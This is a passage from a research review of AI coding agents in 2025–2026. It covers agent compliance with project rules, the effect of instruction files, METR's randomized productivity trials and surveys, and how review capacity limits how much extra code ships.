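Agents often fail to read a project's rules even when the prompt tells them where to find them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the written contribution rules of 12 open-source projects into 823 small programs that each check one rule. They then had four models, each running in two agent programs, carry out 500 tasks in those projects. In one version of the experiment, the prompt gave the web address of the rules and told the agent to read them first. The agents tried to do so in 28.9% of runs and got at least some of the text in 12.6%. Many attempts failed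 for mundane reasons, such as a limit on how much output a command can return. GPT-5.6 Luna tried to read the rules in at least half of its runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4%.

Finding the right code is a separate problem, and the best way to search depends on what the agent needs. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared two designs on questions about codebases. In one, the agent used semantic search. In the other, which Claude Code and Codex use, it delegated the search to a second agent, which explored the files with text commands and returned a short report to keep raw output out of the first agent's context window. Across four models, semantic search led to correct answers 65.2% of the time. Delegation did so 46.2% of the time and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. In 41.8% of the delegated design's failures, the information went wrong in the hand-off between the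 two agents, usually resulting in a confident wrong answer. The questions required only reading, so the gap may be different when agents write code.

*Better Call Grep* (2026) found text search better than semantic search at locating the definitions of named functions and variables. But *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes agents that find the line where a function is used and stop there, without following it to the code that does the work. Its remedy is to add short comments to the code that point to related functions and files.

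*ContextBench* (2026) compared five agents running on GPT-5 and found that sophisticated designs did not necessarily retrieve better code. *SWE Context Bench* (2026), which has 1,476 tasks, reports that reusing material from earlier tasks helps only when that material is compact and correctly chosen.

### What instruction files change

Instruction files should help with two of the causes, because a team can use them to record unwritten rules and to put written ones where the agent will see them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 438 tasks, 300 from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked without a file, with a model-generated file and, on the 138 tasks, with the developers' own file.

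Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and by 2 points on the others. Files written by the developers raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could explain each of these changes, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%.

The agents acted on the context files. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task on average when a context file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and opened more files when they had a context file. Most context files contained an overview of the codebase, but the overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

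Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect in 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed the tests in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed an effect of 20 percentage points, so the near misses are more informative than the pass rates. In the near misses, the agents had connected a check wrongly or chosen the wrong design, mistakes that no fact in a context file would have prevented.

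A warning did help in the instruction file for opshin, a compiler, whose full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. When the file included that fact, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), as Khatri summarises it, also reports shorter running times with instruction files.

Both trials judged success by tests, so they could not detect better fit, the benefit that a team would most want from its file.

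He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, measured tests and rules separately. Their tool, RepoNorm, reads a project's documents, settings and code and lists its rules, each with the evidence for it and the files it applies to. It can also infer unwritten rules. For example, it worked out from several functions in Jinja, a library for producing web pages, what a function that picks one item from a list should return when the list is empty.

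On 121 tasks, the rule list raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance with contribution rules, such as those on documentation and changelogs, from 33.8% to 49.2%. Two other models improved by 8 and 11 points. Generated documentation of the same projects barely changed compliance, which agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding on overviews. The share of tasks that passed the tests rose by 6 to 9 points, but chance could explain the increase.

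### Rules that agents read and still break

Four experiments test whether missing information is the only reason agents break a project's rules, by comparing agents with and without the relevant rules. Dang and colleagues put all of a project's rules in one local file, which the agents opened in 91.6% of runs. *SWE-Gate* withheld or supplied the reviewer's requirement for each repair. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted design rules from old code reviews and gave agents the relevant ones so they could revise their first attempt. He, Zhang and colleagues supplied RepoNorm's list.

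| Experiment | What the percentages count | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, four models in the OpenHands agent | Applicable rules broken | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| *SWE-Gate*, GPT-5.5 | Working repairs that broke the reviewer's requirement | 45.4% | 29.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixes that broke at least one design rule | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| He, Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Contribution rules broken | 66.2% | 50.8% |

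The rules removed between about a sixth and a third of the violations. The four measures differ, so the rows can't be compared. About half of the violations that Dang and colleagues counted in working solutions concern the agent's conduct, such as committing before running the tests, and can't be seen in the code.

Habits from training probably explain part of the remainder. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, agents followed 84% of the rules on language style without being given them, and supplying the rules added less than two percentage points. Most projects use much the same style, so a model's habits already match it. Supplying the rules about commits raised compliance from 63% to 90%, because agents could not have guessed them. For example, Django and Flask are both toolkits for building websites, but Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask forbids one.

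Cases where a habit conflicts with a rule the agent has read are harder. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that had instructions to reuse a project's existing minimum and maximum functions. It reused them but also kept its own version, which the code still used in some cases. The agent may have misunderstood the rule, so the case does not prove that it kept its own version out of habit.

McMillan tested Claude Code with an instruction that was hard to misunderstand, a rule to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to none of 524 functions. With it, the model complied about 60% to 68% of the time, whether the file had 25 lines or 500 and wherever the rule appeared in it. The odds of compliance tended to fall by about 5.6% with each additional function the model wrote in a session, though McMillan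 noticed this pattern only during the analysis.

The kind of task affected compliance more than the file did. Compliance was 71% when the agent built a new page and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The code around the sidebar had no such comments, and the agent may have followed the same style, but one task of each kind is too few to establish the reason.

For rules like these, an automatic check works better than another sentence in the file. The relevant checks by Dang and colleagues all finish in about a fifth of a second per run, so a team could run them after every edit and show the agent each failure. The researchers used them only to score finished work.

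Higher test scores have not brought better fit with a project's design. When Yu and colleagues ran four models in the same agent program, the share of tasks that passed the tests ranged from 13% to 43%, but the share that met all applicable design rules ranged only from 39% to 50%. Whether a fix passed its tests was almost unrelated to whether it respected the design. We would expect this if model developers had trained and compared models mainly by tests. However, none of these experiments trained a model to follow a project's rules, so they don't show whether rewarding fit would help.

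Rewarding fit with the codebase may also lead models to write code that passes fewer tests. In *SWE-Gate*, giving models the requirement left GPT-5.5's success on functional tests almost unchanged but lowered it by 3 to 10 points for the three weaker models. Most of the models Yu and colleagues tested also passed fewer tests after revising their work to follow the design rules.

### Missing information or a lasting limit

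Mandl and Mandl treat misfit largely as an engineering problem. The software around a model, which they call the harness, determines what information the model receives, what it may do and how people check the result, so a team can improve all three. In LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher at the University of Auckland, expects AI-written code to keep improving but thinks "architectural fit is still going to be a problem". Annie Vella, an engineer at Westpac New Zealand, adds that agents have trouble knowing where to look in a system with many separate parts. New employees duplicate code for the same reason, she says, but they can talk to each other.

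The experiments support the tooling view up to a point. Compliance rose whenever researchers supplied the rules, and much of what looks like private knowledge is recorded somewhere. Yu and colleagues extracted 10,885 design rules from review discussions. One discussion concerned a Django bug that caused duplicate results. Developers had accepted an obvious fix, withdrawn it because it failed with one type of database, and settled on another almost ten years later. An agent running on Gemini 3 Pro proposed the withdrawn fix and passed every benchmark test. The reason to avoid that fix was public, but in a discussion the agent had not read.

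However, most of the violations in the four experiments remained even after the agents had the rules. Neither side of the dispute explains these violations well, because the information was neither missing nor unwritten. This part of the problem seems the most likely to shrink as models improve. In *SWE-Gate*, GPT-5.5 met the requirement in 70.5% of its working repairs, against 46.4% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. The experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch AI suggests that the problem has not gone away.

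The case for a lasting limit rests on rules that are neither written down nor visible in the code. Benchmarks can't test such rules, so they can't measure how often a change goes wrong because of an unrecorded decision like the shop's. A new employee wouldn't know about that decision either, but she would learn of it in her first review and remember it. An agent often starts the next task without that history, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). Someone can save the review comment in the instruction file, so this part of the limit depends on keeping that file up to date.

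A smaller part of the problem would remain even with perfect records. Sometimes nobody decides whether discounts may stack until someone starts building the feature, and then the agent has to ask. In 38 of McMillan's 150 trials with Claude Opus 4.7, the model returned a question instead of code. Nobody was there to answer, so those trials produced no code. In a company, a short answer might have prevented a misfit, though it would also have taken someone's time.

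### What it costs to write the context down

The developers' instruction files in the trial by Gloaguen and colleagues averaged 641 words. Typing that much takes less than an hour, but deciding what to include takes longer, because the useful rules are the ones experienced developers no longer notice. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out whatever the project's general introduction already covers.

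A tool such as RepoNorm can write a first draft of the rules, but a developer who knows the codebase would still have to find the wrong ones. When He, Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of the tool's rules, 86% were right.

The file then needs upkeep. If the shop later allows two discount codes per order and nobody updates the file, the agent will still build the old rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to maintain such files like configuration, the settings that control a running system, and gives examples from its author's own tools where the stated number of rules no longer matched the actual number. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,387 instruction files in 1,000 projects, in four formats for different agents. A team that uses several agents may have to change the same rule in several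 places.

The extra computing is cheap by comparison. With the developers' files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $1.30 per task instead of $1.15.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends three hours writing the instruction file and half an hour a month keeping it current, or 540 minutes in the first year. If the file saves five minutes of rework on each AI-written change, the team breaks even after 108 changes, about two a week. A busy team easily makes that many, but a small side project may never do so. The five minutes are a guess, because the trials of instruction files measured test results, compliance and computing costs but not the time people spent on rework.

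## Whether developers finish tasks faster

Several other trials have timed developers with and without AI. Those using AI took anywhere from less than half as long to about a fifth longer. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tasks, the tools and when the researchers stopped the clock. Researchers also disagree on what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the field and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. Most trials time only the code's author, so they leave out the time spent by the reviewer in the invoice example and by the colleague who finds the second price function months later.

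### Early trials with completions

The best-known early trial used a small, self-contained task. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 programmers to write a basic web server. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. The programmers could see the tests that the server had to pass, and they did not have to fit their code into an existing codebase. The time excluded review and maintenance, because nobody was going to use the server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, add that a basic web server probably resembles much of the code that models learn from, which may favour the AI.

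In *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a larger task. Those with AI took about 21% less time, though the margin of error was wide. The researchers had made up this task too, so nobody had to maintain the code afterwards, and the engineers did not know it as well as people know code they look after.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) reports three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. A randomly chosen group got access to an AI tool that suggests code completions. According to the summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most.

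These experiments counted pull requests, not the time spent on each task. If developers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, finishing 26% more tasks would mean spending about 21% less time on each (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79). But the count would also rise if developers split their changes into more pull requests or worked late.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial in which 16 regular contributors to well-known open-source projects worked on real tasks in those projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, were about ten years old, and had high standards for contributions.

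Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. Because developers had fixed the list beforehand, splitting a task into more pull requests would not have improved the result. When allowed AI, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time.

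Developers recorded the time they spent before opening the pull request and the time they spent on changes the reviewer asked for. The measure therefore includes their own time prompting, reading and fixing code, and reworking it to fit the codebase. It leaves out the reviewer's time and any cleanup after the merge.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

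Some tasks took minutes and others hours, so METR used the forecasts to compare like with like. It fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log E

where T is the time a task took, E is the time the developer had expected it to take by hand, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β measures how much AI changes the time between tasks that developers had expected to be equally long, and e^β − 1 turns it into a percentage. A β of 0.174 corresponds to 19% longer. The plain averages differ by 34%, but the coin flips had happened to give AI slightly harder tasks, and the equation removes that difference.

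### Where the extra time went

Developers recorded their screens, and METR labelled what they were doing about every ten seconds. After discarding broken or doubtful recordings, METR had 84 hours of video from 74 tasks. When AI was available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the difference on prompting, waiting and reading the AI's output, and were idle slightly more often. Reading and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. On a 119-minute task, that is about 15 minutes, not counting time spent prompting.

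Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggested changes, according to Cursor's usage logs. They often read, tested or edited a suggestion before rejecting it, so rejected suggestions also took time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a task with AI, then threw all the changes away and did it by hand. All the developers said they had to modify the AI code they accepted, and 56% said they often needed to make major changes to clean it up. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code.

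Very little of this rework happened after review. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes reviewers requested when they were allowed to use AI and 9 minutes when they weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. They had contributed to these projects for years and knew what reviewers would object to, so they fixed code that didn't suit the project before submitting it. A newcomer might have submitted the same draft and left the reviewer to find the problems.

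METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two concern the codebases, which were large and complex and had some unwritten rules. One developer knew that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, and found such things very hard to convey to a model. Another explanation is that the AI's output was unreliable, as the acceptance rate suggests. The developers' expertise also left the AI less to contribute, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks they knew well.

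The last factor is that developers were too optimistic about the AI's usefulness. They did not have to use it, so if they had judged its usefulness correctly, being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down on average. The slowdown therefore suggests that they used it when they should not have. METR presents all five factors as suggestive because 16 developers are too few to test 21 explanations separately.

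### How well the slowdown holds up

METR reran the analysis to check for several flaws that could have produced the slowdown by accident.

| Possible flaw | Check | Slowdown with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their time | Use the length of the recordings | 25%, against 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| Developers left assigned tasks unfinished | Keep only developers who finished all of them | 21% |
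| The AI editor was unfamiliar | Keep only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Some pull requests had no review yet | Assume an hour of rework on one side and none on the other | 14% to 23% |

It is harder to rule out that developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, but chance could explain that difference, and extra lines need not mean extra function. The developers who said their tasks had grown were also slowed down less than the others.

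Inexperience is another possible explanation, because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR saw no improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more experience than that appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which many readers took to mean that skilled users would gain. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they too had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. With both developers included, the estimated speedup for experienced users is roughly zero.

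The sample is also small, with only 16 developers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that earlier trials in which developers brought their own work were more realistic but tended to have few participants. METR's interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, and an alternative method that treats the developers as a sample of a larger population gives a somewhat wider interval. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the large time savings these developers expected than it is for a slowdown.

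The result also reflects the AI tools available at the time, since developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. METR warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar codebases, and expected that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers.

### The gap between expected and measured time

Almost everyone METR asked had expected the opposite result. It collected forecasts from the developers, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts. The economists and experts knew the design of the trial and had a financial incentive to be accurate. The table applies each group's average forecast to a task that takes 100 minutes by hand.

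| Whose estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers, before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers, after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the difference AI would make. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it.

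The developers still misjudged AI's effect on their speed even after they had recorded their own times. A developer who spent 119 minutes on a task and believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand, but the measured figure is 100. The mistake is presumably in the estimate of the time by hand, which the developer never observes.

Lower effort may also make the work feel faster. Some developers told METR that tasks took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. They may have enjoyed the work more, or still believed that it was faster.

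### The follow-up and the people who stayed out of it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, and METR again chose at random whether developers could use AI on each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

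| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 16 | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data alone cannot rule out that AI made no difference. The change among returning developers is still striking, because their interval overlaps the earlier one only where tasks took 2% to 9% longer. But the earlier figure covers all 16 developers, and the ten who came back may not be typical of them.

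METR (2026) thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates, because people avoided the trial when they expected AI to help them most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. An agent would cut five of them to 40 minutes and make no difference to the other five. Her average with AI would be 70 minutes, a saving of 30%. If she kept the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, it would measure no saving.

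Suppose a developer has ten tasks, five of which an AI agent does well. She knows that a coin flip may require her to work without AI on any task she submits to the trial, so she withholds three of those five. Of the seven she submits, two would take 40 minutes with AI and five would take 100, an average of 83 minutes. The average by hand is 100 minutes, so the trial measures a saving of 17%.

Suppose also that a second developer would save 50% on every task but never joins the trial because he refuses to do half his work by hand. The average saving for the two developers is 40%, but the trial's estimate is still 17%.

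One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. Others submitted such tasks but did not finish them when they had to work without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to manual work. If developers abandon the slowest manual tasks, working by hand looks quicker than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part, so not all of the refusals show how much developers valued AI.

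This argument assumes developers can tell where AI would save time, but in the first trial they were wrong even about whether it helped on average. If the people who refused were only overconfident about AI, their absence did little to skew the result. However, a developer is less likely to be mistaken about the difference between two hours and 20 hours than about a saving of 20%. A minority of developers withheld tasks, and the tasks they withheld were also a minority, which limits the size of the bias.

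Other problems may have pushed the result in either direction. Parallel work with agents made some time records unreliable. Some developers also said that using AI changed the quality of their finished work or how many tests and documents they wrote, so the times with and without AI may not be for equivalent work. By late 2025, AI was probably saving experienced open-source developers some time, but the trial does not show how much.

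Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Vibe Coding* that AI saves time on new code and saves less, or adds time, on mature codebases. This popular explanation would explain why the web-server trial and METR's first trial disagree, but Michels and colleagues found no study designed to test it. In METR's second trial, the new developers came from a more varied set of projects than the returning developers, including smaller and younger ones, yet their estimated saving was smaller. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely and the selection problem affects both.

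### Giving everyone the same task

Developers cannot hold back their best tasks if the researchers set the task, and they have less reason to refuse to take part if everyone gets some form of AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that had both features. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further.

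Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The comparison counts only active human time, which avoids the confusion over parallel work in the second trial. The speedup suggests that results from early 2026 are already out of date for the strongest tools, at least on tasks of this kind.

The pilot does not show how long the task would take without AI, so multiplying 1.8 by the results of the earlier trials would not be valid. Running time is also easy to measure, so an agent can keep trying changes until the code runs faster. There is no comparable number for how well a feature fits a shop's audit layer.

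In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also compared two kinds of AI, but added a second task. They first had 54 computer-science students build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their code. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately.

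Both groups then extended their own game, for example by adding a reset button and another way to win, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group was no faster at this, and most of its lead in accuracy disappeared. It had also done much worse on questions about what its own code contained and how it worked. Students who pasted in the task text or accepted edits automatically understood the least.

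A trial that stopped after the first task would have counted the whole gain and missed the later loss. However, that loss depends on the author having to work without the agent, and most developers would use it again for the second task. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The students were building a game on their own page, so they had no conventions or reviewers to satisfy.

### What developers report

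Surveys reach far more people than trials do, and they can cover tasks that developers refuse to do without AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Of these, 87 were software engineers, and most of the rest were researchers, academics, students, founders and managers. METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work they produced with it.

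The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected the increase in speed to be larger than the increase in value, because people take on extra tasks with AI.

METR describes a hypothetical academic who spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work without AI and four hours building a small website with it. The website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, or 120 hours, so her tasks that week would have taken 156 hours without AI. She has worked 3.9 times as fast, but if the website matters little to her research, the value of her week's work has hardly changed.

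*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models the same effect mathematically, using a person who divides limited time among tasks to get the most value from it. The speedup is smallest on the tasks the person did before AI and largest on the tasks the person does now, and the gain in value lies between the two. In the academic's week, the speedup is 1 on the old tasks and 3.9 on the current ones, and the gain in value is slightly over 1. METR's trials fall between the two speedups, because by 2025 developers were already choosing their tasks with AI in mind.

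What workers say they use agents for fits this account. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a company case study, only 31% of 74 respondents named faster work on their usual tasks as the main value of a coding agent, and 30% named work in unfamiliar code, domains or technologies. Asked what had come of the past week's tasks, 59% chose experiments and learning that had not yet produced anything tangible. The question about hours saved did not cover the mental effort of working with agents or the time respondents spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

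METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the gains reported in its own survey. Apart from its own staff and their contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may contain many enthusiasts. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier perception gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

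Looking back, survey respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this roughly matches what the developers in its first trial believed at the time, although the trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the survey estimate may be right for its respondents. But its similarity to a belief that the trial contradicted is a reason to discount the threefold speed reported for 2026 as well.

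### Working backwards from finished code

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's Codex are based on merged pull requests rather than developers' memories. For each pull request, Epoch AI gave three language models the description, the size of the change in each file, the commit messages and a sample of the changed code. The models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase would need to make the same change by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided it evenly over the days on which the author had made commits, and added up the hours for each person and day.

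| Quarter | Active days of core contributors | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The shares stayed low through the second half of 2025 and rose sharply in 2026, roughly when METR's developers began to refuse to work without AI. Both kinds of evidence therefore show a change in the same direction. Even in the last quarter, 75% of active days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

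These estimates of effort do not show how long anyone worked. A contributor who spends two days planning and makes all the commits on the third would appear to have done three days' work in one. METR found that similar estimates from full records of agent sessions fell within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but Epoch AI gave its models only the finished change and some information about it, so METR's check does not apply to these estimates.

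A constant error in the models' estimates would not change the upward trend, but an error that grows with the length of the code would distort it. Agents tend to write more lines for the same function, and a model may overestimate the work as a result. Epoch AI instructed the models to judge difficulty rather than size, but it had no actual times to check the estimates against. The 41 contributors build a coding agent for a living and probably use one more than most developers do.

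METR (2026) published a researcher's estimate of the overall speedup at Anthropic, based on an eightfold increase in merged code. If writing code used to take half of researchers' time and nothing else became faster, a standard economic formula gives a speedup of 8 raised to the power 0.5, or 2.83. The estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Some of the researcher's colleagues disagree, and the result depends on whether a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did before. If half of the new code is padding, the same formula gives 2.

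## What extra code costs reviewers, and how much of it ships

Most trials don't count code reviewers' time, and reviewers now have far more to read. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was about 110 million pull requests, roughly six times the March number.

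### A queue in front of the reviewers

Suppose the online shop's reviewers have a total of five hours a day for code review and each pull request takes half an hour, so they can review ten a day. Developers open eight, so the reviewers keep up. Then the team adopts agents and opens twelve a day. The reviewers still handle ten, so the backlog grows by two a day. After 20 working days, 40 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits four days for review. Developers are opening 50% more pull requests, but the team merges only 25% more, and writing code faster would not increase merges.

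If the agents' drafts also take longer to read, say 37.5 minutes each, the reviewers handle only eight a day. The team then merges as many changes as before it had agents, and the queue grows twice as fast.

| Invented numbers | Before agents | More drafts | More drafts, each slower to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened per day | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Review time for each | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
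| Most that reviewers can handle per day | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Merged per day | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Waiting after 20 working days | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Wait for a new pull request | Under a day | 4 days | 10 days |

Delays grow before reviewers reach their limit, because pull requests arrive unevenly. For a single queue with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of review capacity in use. If reviews average 30 minutes and the team has five hours a day for them, eight pull requests a day put u at 0.8 and the average wait at 4 × 30 = 120 minutes of reviewing time. Opening 19% more, or nine and a half a day, raises u to 0.95 and the average wait to 19 × 30 = 570 minutes, which is almost five times as long and nearly two days of reviewing.

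The wait for review takes up nobody's working time, but the author has to remember the change when the comments arrive, and a colleague may have merged something that conflicts with it by then.

Several works, including *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), explain the pattern with Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory which holds that speeding up any step except the slowest does not raise a system's output. The paper puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the work in software development. If a tool did that part instantly and the rest took as long as before, a team could produce at most 33% to 54% more. This limit assumes that the rest of the work does not grow, but the right-hand column of the table shows that it does.

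In LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026), Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI company &above, says that its projects have gone from three or four open pull requests at a time to more than 20, and that review is now about half of a developer's job. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders LeadDev surveyed named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, paid for the survey, and respondents' opinions don't show how much work gets through review.

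### Records from hundreds of firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from the analytics company Jellyfish to study how much of the extra code ships. The August version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The records include code activity on GitHub, tasks in the tracking program Jira, calendars, staff data and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Teams mark a Jira task, called an issue, as resolved once the work is live in the product, so resolved issues are closer to finished work than pull requests are.

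The two economists compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Suppose one firm's monthly pull requests rise from 1,000 to 1,300 after it adopts agents, while a firm that has not yet adopted them goes from 1,000 to 1,070 over the same months. The estimated effect is 23%, assuming the adopter's pull requests would otherwise have grown by 7% too. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption on the grounds that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

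With the earlier assistants, commits rose by 9%, the only statistically significant change. Agents had larger effects, increasing lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues rose slightly, but chance could explain the change, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

In November, Chen and Stratton updated the study with data to August 2026. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the new results. The August review figures in the table come from an AI-written Pipeline Mag article, *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). The two versions of the study may define review time differently.

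| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The newer estimate for finished work is higher than the highest value consistent with the August data. Better agents, more practice with them or the different set of firms could each explain the difference. Agents now appear to increase finished work as well as the amount of code, though Chen and Stratton's evidence for the increase in finished work is still weak.

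Most of the extra code does not lead to more finished work. If pull requests rise by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, the team resolves about 16% fewer issues per pull request than before. This gap could arise because issues became larger, so for the August version Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average prediction did not change after firms adopted AI.

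A firm could also benefit by using fewer hours to produce the same output. In the August data, agents had no measurable effect on total employment, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and allows a fall of up to 13.8%. The estimates could therefore have missed a moderate saving in engineers' time, but they are unlikely to have missed a halving of the time it takes to produce software.

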